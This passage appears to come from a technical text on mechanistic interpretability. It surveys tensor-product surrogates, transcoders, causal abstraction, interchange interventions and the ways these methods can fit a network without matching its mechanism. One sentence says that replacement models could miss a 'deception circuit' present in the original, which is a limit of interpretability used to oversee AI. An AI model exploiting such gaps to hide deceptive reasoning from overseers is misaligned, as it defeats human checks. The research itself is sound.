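Suppose a recurrent network reads a sequence of digits and then writes it out again. One part, the encoder, compresses the sequence into a vector, and another part, the decoder, produces the output from that vector alone. The vector must somehow store the order of the digits as well as their identities. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested a proposal that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published in 1990. Each digit is a "filler" that occupies a "role", such as first place, and fillers and roles both have vectors. The surrogate's version of the encoding is

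M · flatten(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …).

The product f ⊗ r is a table whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number in f times the b-th number in r. Flattening turns the table into a list, and the matrix M maps that list to a vector of the same length as the network's vector.

For example, suppose the digits 5 and 2 have the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the first and second places have the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sequence 5, 2 then gives a table with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), while 2, 5 gives rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying either table by (1, 0) recovers the vector of the first digit. If both places had the role vector (1, 0), the two sequences would give identical tables, which wouldn't show the order of the digits.

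The investigator constrains the surrogate's structure by choosing which role each digit receives. McCoy and colleagues compared six schemes. Left-to-right roles give a digit's position counted from the start, right-to-left roles give its position counted from the end, and bidirectional roles give both. Tree roles give its position in a branching tree, and neighbour roles give the digits on either side of it. In the bag-of-words scheme every digit has the same role, so the surrogate records which digits occur but not where. For each scheme, they chose the filler vectors, role vectors and M to minimise the average squared distance between the surrogate's vectors and the encoder's.

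Squared distance is hard to interpret by itself, since a small error may or may not change the decoder's output. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave the surrogate's vector to the network's own decoder, without further training, and measured how often the output was right, which they call substitution accuracy. The table shows this accuracy for four training tasks, averaged over five networks per task. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends.

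| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The contrast between left-to-right and right-to-left roles is especially convincing because the two surrogates have the same number of parameters. The success of bidirectional roles is less clear evidence. Sequences of up to six digits need six left-to-right roles but 21 bidirectional ones, so the bidirectional surrogate is more flexible, and it contains the other two as special cases. But flexibility alone doesn't produce a good fit. Neighbour roles, which can number as many as 121, did badly on every task that depends on order.

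For networks built to process sequences as trees, only tree roles fitted well. When McCoy and colleagues combined different encoders and decoders, the decoder mostly determined which roles fitted. That makes sense if training shapes the encoding to suit the decoder. None of the six schemes fitted networks that processed the sequence in both directions, but these networks had also learned the copying task less well, with an accuracy of 0.83.

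### Sentence encoders

McCoy and colleagues then fitted the same surrogates to four existing networks that turn English sentences into vectors. Structured roles improved the fit only a little. For InferSent, a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the error was 0.19 with a bag of words and 0.16 with tree roles, the best scheme. Errors are scaled so that a fit to random vectors would score 1. The largest gain was for a tree-shaped network trained on the sentiment of film reviews, where the error fell from 0.27 to 0.17.

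They also trained classifiers on the original sentence vectors and checked whether the classifiers gave the same answers for the surrogate's vectors. A bag of words did about as well as any structure for sentiment, paraphrase and similarity, but worse for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the classifier for one tree-shaped network gave the same answer on 76% of examples when the surrogate used tree roles and 58% when it used a bag of words.

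A separate test found more structure. Under left-to-right roles, the vector for "I see now" minus the vector for "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because both differences leave only "now" in third place. Under right-to-left roles, the other words don't cancel, because adding "now" changes their roles. McCoy and colleagues built many such equations, each of which should hold only for certain schemes. All four networks satisfied the equations for bidirectional or tree roles better than those for a bag of words. The researchers tentatively conclude that the vectors combine a bag of words with some incomplete structure, though they allow that the networks might use an untested scheme.

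The two results are compatible. Squared error gives the most weight to whatever varies most, which in these vectors is probably the choice of words. A surrogate can therefore omit word order and still fit almost as well, just as Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers could omit weak but important features.

### Learning the roles

A poor fit from six hand-written role schemes is weak evidence against structure, because the right scheme may not be among them. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) uses a second network to choose the roles. This network reads the input and assigns each word a mixture of up to 50 role vectors, with a penalty that favours a single role per word.

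The target network translated commands into actions, for example "jump opposite left" into two left turns and a jump. It got 98.5% of new commands right. Learned roles reached a substitution accuracy of 95%. The best hand-written scheme, neighbour roles, reached 44%, and none of the other hand-written schemes exceeded 11%.

The large improvement might come from the extra freedom. A network that reads the whole command can encode information about other words in the mixture of roles it assigns to each word. Soulos and colleagues partly addressed this by forcing every word to have exactly one role and refitting the surrogate, which still scored 92%. But even a single role can carry information about the rest of the command. Role 17, for example, appeared only in commands containing "after". The researchers therefore used the training commands to write an explicit procedure for assigning roles,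 which predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of the test commands. This procedure matters more than the improved fit because it turns a flexible surrogate into a definite hypothesis that others can check.

They also edited the encodings. To change "jump opposite left" to "jump around left", they subtracted the product for "opposite" in its role, added the product for "around", and passed the result to the decoder. If the new word changed the roles of other words, they updated those too. The decoder usually produced the actions for the new command, even after several edits in a row. A surrogate that only described the encoding as a whole could have passed the substitution test but failed this one.

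With learned roles, the error was 7%, 21% and 41% lower than with a bag of words for three of the four sentence encoders, and slightly higher for the fourth. Soulos and colleagues still found no evidence of compositional structure in these encodings, although they don't regard the result as definitive.

### Tensor products in language models

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) applied the method to current models, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef." The sentences drew on 77 occupations and five verbs, and the roles were subject, verb and object. For three models that produce sentence embeddings (vectors meant to summarise a sentence), the surrogate explained 90 to 94% of the variance on held-out sentences. For three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, it explained 64 to 74% of the variance in the final-layer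 activation at the full stop.

These fits are weaker evidence for tensor products than they seem. Every sentence has the same form, with the subject always the second word, so grammatical, left-to-right and right-to-left roles all make the same predictions. The surrogate also used a vector of at least 128 numbers for each of the 82 words and a vector of four numbers for each of the three roles. With so many dimensions, the matrix that follows can assign any vector to each word in each role, so the vectors for "chef" as subject and "chef" as object can be unrelated. A good fit therefore shows that the activation is roughly a sum of contributions from the three words, but not that a word's contributions in different roles are related.

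An exploratory experiment by Zhang and McCoy bears more directly on that question. They left some combinations of filler and role out of the surrogate's training data and report that the surrogate generalised to them. It could not have done so if each combination had an unrelated vector.

Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the models respond to the differences that the surrogate describes. The prompt was a sentence followed by its unfinished passive version, such as "the student will be seen by the". In ordinary activation patching, researchers copy an activation from a run with one subject into a run with another and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and McCoy instead used the surrogate to calculate how the activation should differ between the two subjects. Across layers and positions, the effects of the calculated patches correlated above 0.999 with those of ordinary patches. The surrogate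 therefore captures the difference that matters to the answer. However, a simpler surrogate with a separate vector for every word in every role could have supplied the same patches.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, faced the same problem of excess dimensions and dealt with it. They studied a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had read the state of each square (empty, or occupied by one player or the other) from the model's activations using 192 directions, one for each state of each square. Lee and colleagues replaced these with a vector for each of the 64 squares, a vector for each of the three states, and a shared map from the activations. When the square vectors had 64 dimensions, this was equivalent to the 192 directions. Reducing them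 to 52 dimensions restricted what the probe could express, but it still read the board with 99% accuracy, using 58% as many parameters.

To interpret this accuracy, they made artificial encodings by assigning a random vector to each state of each square and adding up the vectors for the whole board. A tensor product probe also read these with 99% accuracy, even though the encodings contained no relationship between squares. So the fit alone was not evidence that the Othello model relates one square to another.

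The fitted square vectors were more informative. In the Othello model, the distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random encodings. About 60% of a square's closest matches were its neighbours on the board. Editing the activations changed the model's predicted moves almost exactly as intended, but edits along the 192 separate directions worked about as well, so Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model computes with tensor products.

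### Replacing layers with sparse features

Tensor product surrogates describe the state at one point in the network. Other researchers try to imitate the step from one state to the next. In most layers of a transformer, after attention has moved information between tokens, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. A transcoder is a surrogate for an MLP. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts its output:

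features = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
predicted output = W₂ · features + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error between the predicted and actual outputs, plus a penalty on active features. The transcoder usually has many more features than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active on any one input, so a person may be able to interpret them.

A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs the same activations it receives. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes the move from autoencoders to transcoders as a shift from modelling representation to modelling computation, and thinks researchers, including himself, underestimated how radical it was. Transcoders were attractive because they made circuits much simpler to trace. A feature in one layer adds a fixed vector to the token's state, and a feature in a later layer responds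 to a fixed direction. The direct connection between them is the dot product of those two vectors, which is the same for every input and can be calculated without tracing through the original MLP's neurons.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which tested language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness to the model and how well people could interpret the features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic's researchers introduced the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. The researchers replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with the transcoder, producing a "replacement model" whose steps they could trace for a given prompt. *On the Biology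 of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

An investigator can replace a single MLP with a transcoder or replace every MLP. If the investigator replaces only one, the remaining original layers can sometimes compensate for its errors. If the investigator replaces them all, errors can accumulate because later transcoders receive inputs that earlier ones have distorted. In both cases, the investigator can measure how often the modified network predicts the same next word as the original, or how much worse its predictions become. High scores for replacing single MLPs don't imply a high score for replacing all of them together.

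The investigator can also correct the error on a particular prompt by running the original model, recording the difference between each MLP's actual output and the transcoder's prediction, and adding that difference back as a fixed quantity. If an MLP produces 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, the correction is 2. The corrections guarantee that the replacement reproduces the original exactly, so this agreement is no evidence that the features are right. The size of the corrections is worth reporting because it shows how much of the computation the features leave unexplained. The corrections are also valid only for that prompt. If the investigator then switches off a feature, the true error would probably change, but the recorded correction would still be 2.

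### The right output by another route

Suppose the leftover error is negligible. The transcoder may still compute the outputs differently from the MLP, and Olah built a small example in which this happens. The target network returns the absolute value of each entry in its input, using two neurons per entry:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Most entries of a typical input are zero, and the rest lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly the features that the network uses. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 elsewhere, until it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that responded specifically to that input and produced the whole answer at once. The target network processes this input like any other, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

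The sparsity penalty favours memorising the answer to the repeated input, which takes one active feature, over using the network's own method, which takes three. Olah found that the penalty's strength multiplied by the frequency of repetition determined whether memorising features formed.

A simplified version shows what can go wrong. It covers only inputs without negative entries, which the network returns unchanged, and only their first three entries. One transcoder feature, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), adds equally to all three outputs. Each output also has its own feature, which for the first is ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃).

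| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | 2 |

If inputs like the last one are rare, the transcoder fits almost perfectly and uses fewer features than the true mechanism would. An investigator who examined it would wrongly conclude that the network recognises the pattern (1, 1, 1).

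Olah's proposed fix is to compare how the two respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian is the table of these responses, with an entry for the effect of each input on each output. In the network, changing x₁ affects only y₁. The memorising feature reads all three inputs and writes to all three outputs, so in the transcoder a change in x₁ affects y₂ and y₃ too. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, J and Ĵ. Computing them in full is expensive, so the penalty uses the average of

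|Jv − Ĵv|²

over random directions v. In the toy model this removed the memorising feature, though the features for the three repeated entries remained slightly distorted.

Olah discusses limits to this fix. A transcoder can match the Jacobian by using features that have large weights but are barely active, since these affect the slopes but add little to the usual sparsity penalty. A penalty closer to a simple count of active features reduces the problem. An exact match may also be undesirable in a real model, which probably stores more features than it has neurons. If one feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain one large effect and nine small by-products that there is no reason to reproduce. Olah presents all this as preliminary. The toy example shows that a surrogate can fit a layer's outputs closely and still give the wrong account of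 how the layer produces them, but it cannot show how common this is in language models.

#### Skipped steps

Olah also notes that single-layer transcoders have a safeguard, because each has room for only one step of computation before it must match the network's true state again. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this safeguard, because a feature computed early can write directly to later layers.

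*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that, in a small Boolean network whose mechanism is known, the transcoder represented a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps.

 In that study's abstract, the authors add that widely used sparsity penalties can encourage the rewrite.

Suppose a network takes four bits, a, b, c and d. Its first layer computes whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and its second layer checks that both are true. The answer is "yes" for four of the 16 possible inputs. A cross-layer transcoder can give each of those four inputs its own first-layer feature, which writes the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder then matches the network's state after both layers on every input, but it has no link from the intermediate results to the answer. If we erased the intermediate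 results, the network would fail, but the transcoder would predict no change.

The penalty favours this because an extra connection can add less to it than an extra feature. If the penalty depends on the length of the concatenated vectors that a feature writes, a feature that writes equally to four layers is penalised twice as much as one that writes to a single layer, not four times as much. The penalty could instead count each layer separately, or the surrogate could limit how many layers a feature can reach. Neither change would guarantee that the surrogate finds the right steps, and a short reach would make it harder to represent features that persist across many layers.

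*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* offers only preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. When they do, at least one of the circuits must be wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show which. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, lists proxy fidelity among the field's open problems. A replacement model can match the original's outputs without sharing its mechanism, so a search for "deception circuits" in the replacement could miss one that exists in the original.

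### Encoded and used information

Even a perfect description of an activation does not show which parts of it later layers use. The same review describes how researchers between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information they could read from activations, and it urges care about what the presence of that information implies. Soulos and colleagues point to networks that fail at a task even though their activations contain the information needed to succeed.

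In the sorting networks, a bag-of-words surrogate worked almost as well as any other when McCoy and colleagues passed its vectors to the decoder. The decoder therefore hardly needs the original order of the digits, though the encoder's vector might still contain it. The left-to-right surrogate scored 0.90 on the same task, but this doesn't mean that the decoder uses left-to-right positions, because a surrogate that works can also contain information the decoder doesn't need.

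Variance explained is also a poor guide to what information a network uses. Zhang and McCoy fitted a tensor product surrogate to a recurrent network that reverses sequences. The surrogate missed 17% of the variance in the encodings, yet the decoder produced the right output every time. A simple probe can also miss information that the network uses. In another of their reversing networks, a linear probe recovered the first digit only 59% of the time, although the network never got that digit wrong.

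Edits such as those of Soulos and colleagues come closer to measuring whether the network uses the fitted structure, because they change one part of the description and check for a specific effect. Interchange interventions apply the same idea to the variables of a high-level model. Where an edit is made matters as much as what it changes, especially in a transformer, where the computation at later tokens can use information from many earlier ones.

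Zhang and McCoy's fits to activations at the full stop show why. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe built from the surrogate identified the subject of the sentence from the final-layer activation there 99.7% of the time. But no attention head reads the final layer, so the information there can influence only the model's prediction of the word after the full stop. When Zhang and McCoy patched activations to change which subject the model named at the end of the passive sentence, the patches that worked were at the subject itself in early layers and at the last word of the prompt in late layers.

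## Fit under interventions

Premise 5 requires the surrogate's parts to correspond to parts of the network under intervention. If editing an activation changes the answer, something there affects the output. A hypothesis about the mechanism also predicts what the new answer should be, and the theory of causal abstraction provides a way to test the hypothesis against such predictions.

### One interchange intervention

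Psychologists use the hierarchical equality task to study abstract thought in infants and animals. The subject sees four items and judges whether the first two are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether these two judgements agree. For a star and a circle followed by a smile and a frown, the correct answer is "yes", because the items differ within each pair.

The obvious high-level model has two intermediate variables. P records whether the first pair is the same, Q records whether the second pair is the same, and the answer is "yes" when P and Q agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network that solves the task in this way. Suppose the items x₁ to x₄ are whole numbers from 1 to 5. The network's first layer has four units:

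u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The sum a = u₁ + u₂ is the distance between the first two items, and b = u₃ + u₄ is the distance between the last two. With the signs of two printed weights corrected, the remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

and the answer is "yes" if y is zero. When exactly one of the distances is zero, y is slightly positive and the answer is "no".

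The alignment map matches P with u₁ and u₂, and Q with u₃ and u₄. P counts as "same" when its two units are equal, which happens only when both are zero. To test P, we run the network on a base input but give u₁ and u₂ the values they take on a source input.

| Run | Items | First-layer units | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3, 3, 5, 2 | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0.03 | no |
| Source | 4, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.03 | no |
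| Base with u₁ and u₂ from the source | | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 0 | yes |

Both inputs get "no" when run normally. The swap combines the source's differing first pair with the base's differing second pair, so the high-level model predicts "yes", and the network also outputs "yes". Wrongly matching P with u₁ and u₃ would fail this test, because the swap would then produce the units 3, 0, 0, 0 and the answer "no".

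Interchange intervention accuracy repeats this test over n pairs of a base b and a source s:

accuracy = (1/n) · Σ [N(b, s) = H(b, s)].

N(b, s) is the network's answer after the swap, H(b, s) is the high-level model's, and the bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 if not. If base and source differ in P half the time, the swap should reverse the answer half the time. A swap that never changes the network's answer therefore scores 50%. The hand-built network scores 100% for both variables on every possible pair. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a high-level model with a perfect score as an exact abstraction of the network, and one with a lower score as an approximate abstraction.

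### Learning the alignment

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own units. Suppose two neurons store P in their sum and something else in their difference. Their values are (2, 4) on the base input and (5, 3) on the source input. To swap only P, we take the sum of 8 from the source and keep the base's difference, which gives (3, 5). Replacing only one neuron's value would change both the sum and the difference. But if we first rotate the activations by 45 degrees, the sum and the difference become separate coordinates (up to scale), so we can swap one of them and rotate back.

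*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation. The investigator chooses how many rotated coordinates, k, should hold the variable. The swap then replaces the base activation h_b with

h_b + Rᵀ(R·h_s − R·h_b),

where h_s is the source activation and the k rows of R are perpendicular directions of length one. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's answers after the swaps match the high-level model's as closely as possible. The network's own parameters stay fixed, unlike in methods that train a network to respond correctly to swaps. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k as well.

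The method found perfect alignments in a network trained on a hierarchical equality task. Geiger and colleagues report that the earlier approach, which matched variables with sets of neurons, had failed there, so the rotation was necessary.

### Why this is still a measure of fit

Interchange intervention accuracy is a fit statistic computed over counterfactual queries instead of ordinary inputs, so it is not a direct view of the mechanism. An investigator who learns the alignment selects it because it makes the swaps succeed.

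That selection can have many free parameters, since choosing a k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space takes k(n − k) of them. One GPT-2 experiment described below selects a 256-dimensional subspace from several thousand dimensions, which takes about a million parameters. Testing on held-out pairs of inputs protects against memorised noise, but it doesn't show whether a good fit comes from the network or from the map.

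A surrogate can also score perfectly while missing structure in the network's representations. *Finding Alignments* studied lexical entailment, or whether one word's meaning implies another's. A binary variable for entailment aligned perfectly, but further analysis split its representation into representations of the individual words. The network may therefore have stored which words it saw rather than whether one implied the other. The equality representations could not be split this way, so they are much better evidence that the network computes equality.

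Researchers still often treat a high score as proof of the mechanism. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes high accuracy to mean the network faithfully implements the causal hypothesis. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition to locate variables in language models, uses the score to measure faithfulness.

### Any algorithm can fit

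Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function, not just a rotation. They proved that every algorithm for a task then passes every interchange intervention on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer.
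- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these are plausible for language models, at least approximately. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second, if we ignore rounding error.

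The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one layer and the equality task. Each input produces its own activation vector, so a sufficiently flexible map can translate that vector into P, Q and a serial number for the input. For the base input 3, 3, 5, 2, these are "same", "different" and, say, 714. We then change P to "different". No ordinary input produces the combination "different", "different" and 714, because input 714 has an equal first pair. The network's normal behaviour therefore doesn't constrain how the map translates this combination back into activations. The map can use any unused vector that makes the rest of the network answer "yes", as the algorithm predicts.

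The map can do the same for every other impossible combination. It works as a lookup table of the algorithm's outputs, and the network only has to respond to the vector it receives. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the full proof proceeds layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry information forward.

This argument doesn't depend on how the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting alignment an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

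#### Alignments with untrained networks

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that some of these maps are quite easy to learn. For the equality task, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units and compared maps of increasing flexibility. The simplest matched variables with individual neurons, the next was linear (as powerful as a rotation), and the most flexible was a reversible neural network.

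With linear maps, the accuracy for P and Q fell substantially in the third layer, but with the flexible map it was nearly perfect in every layer. An investigator who used only linear maps might conclude that the network had merged the two comparisons into an answer by the third layer. The results with the flexible map give no evidence for that conclusion.

They then applied the maps to networks with random weights, and the most flexible map still reached more than 80%. These networks had not learned to compare the first pair with the second, but their activations retained enough information about the items for the map to make the comparison.

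Sutter and colleagues found a more extreme result in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, which they tested on indirect object identification. In this task, a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced, and outputs the other name. Only the two largest Pythia models learned the task, yet the flexible map reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

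Training affected only how simple an accurate map could be. For the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, including long before the model learned the task at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

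### The dilemma

If we allow only linear maps and find no good fit, the network may not use the variable, or it may store it in a form that a linear map cannot isolate. A good fit with flexible maps does not settle whether the network computes the variable, because the map may have computed it instead. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose a map's complexity.

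Some small recurrent networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite networks trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position. As of 2025, however, they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. A practical argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information.

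Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view for indirect object identification because the linear map's accuracy rose with the model's, but they admit that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

### Are linear maps safe?

Doubts about linear maps predate the theorem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recounts a dispute over an "interpretability illusion" that Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described. The illusion arises when a swap changes the output through a normally inactive pathway, while the feature the investigator meant to manipulate has no effect.

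An activation of three numbers (w, u, v) is enough to produce it. Suppose w is +1 for inputs with some feature and −1 for inputs without it. On every input, u has the same value as w, but nothing later in the network uses u. The output is the sign of w + 2v, and v is zero on all ordinary inputs, so the real mechanism uses w.

Suppose distributed alignment search selects the direction halfway between u and v. The base is (−1, −1, 0) and the source is (1, 1, 0). Swapping along that direction adds 1 to both u and v, so the result is (−1, 0, 1). The output changes from negative to positive, as a high-level model with this feature predicts. The investigator therefore gets perfect accuracy, even though the network ignores u and never uses the pathway through v.

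Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that an ignored component doesn't make an alignment wrong. Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the original paper. Suppose a different network records the feature only by writing it equally into u and v, and the next layer reads only v. The halfway direction then correctly describes what the network wrote, although we can still split it into a part the next layer ignores and a part it uses. According to Sutter and colleagues, the reply also attributed the illusions to particular ways of evaluating swaps and said that the illusions depend on the definition of causality.

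The reply is right that such a split does not prove an illusion. But interchange intervention accuracy is perfect in both of these networks, so it cannot identify the faithful alignment. Ordinary activations can identify it, because v varies only in the second network. The swap in the first network also creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such states divergent. According to *Parasite Features*, that paper separates harmless divergence from divergence that activates hidden pathways.

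#### Parasite features

A map can also exploit an active pathway that normally does something else, so checking for inactive pathways isn't enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues demonstrated this with the deliberately absurd hypothesis that Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, chooses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

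One direction in the model's activations separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can join the two, so that swapping in a feminine subject pushes the activation towards plural verbs, even though the model itself doesn't use gender to choose between singular and plural. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. It strongly changed the verb in the predicted direction on held-out sentences.

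They prove that an invertible linear map can do this perfectly whenever three conditions hold. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, another must control the output once the activation moves far enough along it, and the spread within each group must be small compared with that distance. The two directions need not be connected in the network.

Rotations are less vulnerable, and some geometry shows why. If the selected direction makes an angle θ with the separating direction, and the controlling direction is perpendicular to the separating one, a swap moves the activation along the controlling direction by

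(gap between the groups) · cos θ · sin θ,

which is never more than half the gap. A general linear map can stretch this movement as much as it needs. For rotations, Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar theorem with stricter conditions. In their experiments they used a rotation followed by an arbitrary linear map of just two coordinates, and this small addition worked much better than the rotation alone.

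Their other experiment is more worrying because it concerns a mechanism that researchers had seriously proposed, whereas nobody would believe the absurd hypothesis. When adding two-digit numbers, a model might compute a variable that records whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, replacing the base's value of that variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers couldn't find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues got high accuracy with their slightly more flexible map.

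They then removed the two dimensions that the map had selected. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions, so addition hardly depends on the dimensions that supposedly carry the one. A backup pathway could have hidden the damage, as in the network with two pathways, and the researchers acknowledge this. More tellingly, they could use the same separation between carrying and not carrying to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which have nothing to do with carrying. Their results don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the model or in a non-linear form.

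Their maps of the selected dimensions suggest another check, which is whether the separating and controlling directions are perpendicular. They were for the two parasite features but not for real subject-verb agreement. I would not rely on this check alone.

 

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites evidence that the directions that detect a concept are generally nearly perpendicular to those that steer it, so a perpendicular pair may sometimes belong to a genuine feature.

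### Generalisation to unseen inputs

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, if any alignment map at all makes the swaps succeed, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

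They illustrate the difference with a second circuit for the equality task. It computes P, but works out the final answer directly from all four items without computing Q. We can still define Q as whether P agrees with the final answer, and this definition gives the right value on every input. However, to set P in this circuit without changing Q, we would have to rewire the part that computes the answer. We can therefore describe the circuit with the two-step algorithm, but few people would say that the circuit solves the task in two steps.

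For Geiger and colleagues, such a description explains a system only if it helps predict what the system will do in new cases. If we explain a child's success at the task with shapes and faces by a general judgement of sameness, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. Similarly, an alignment that reflects how a network works should still hold when the items change.

This test does catch some flexible maps. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained and tested with different names, the learned map for indirect object identification scored poorly, so its earlier success on held-out texts had depended on familiar names. A poor score is most informative if a simpler map passes the same test on the same network. Otherwise, the network itself may treat the new names differently.

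Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter, Minder and colleagues found the maps strikingly hard to learn, but this is true of only one algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. The other algorithms were much easier to align, even with random networks, so the difficulty of learning the maps does little to prevent spurious fits.

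Requiring a map to generalise would not necessarily expose a parasite feature either. A model that separates men from women and controls verb number probably does both in a wide range of sentences, so a map that joins the two abilities could work in new sentences too. The requirement works well against maps that memorise, but less well against maps that connect two general features.

### Accuracy against complexity

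An investigator can report the accuracy of maps at several levels of complexity, rather than choosing one level, and compare the target network with a null network. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the eight-layer map did equally well before the model was trained, so its accuracy gives no evidence about the mechanism. The linear map became more accurate as the model trained, which is evidence that the model came to represent the order of the names in a more accessible form.

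Researchers faced the same choice with probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues list several proposals from that debate, such as plotting accuracy against complexity and measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, but say the debate never reached a solution. Complexity also has no natural scale, since a linear map of a large layer can have more parameters than a non-linear map of a small one.

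Random networks are also too easy a comparison for parasite features. Pythia-1B learned to control verb number, and a random network probably has no direction that controls it as reliably. The absurd hypothesis about feminine subjects could therefore fit Pythia-1B much better than it fits a random network. A better control would be to keep the trained network, fit the same kind of map to many nonsensical high-level models, and check that the serious one scores clearly higher. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests intermediate controls, such as partly trained networks and networks in which only one block has random weights.

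### Independent evidence about encoding

The other option is to find evidence about how the network works that doesn't depend on fitting an alignment to the favoured algorithm. Removing the selected dimensions, as in the addition experiment, is a simple example. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a more general method for testing whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how either works.

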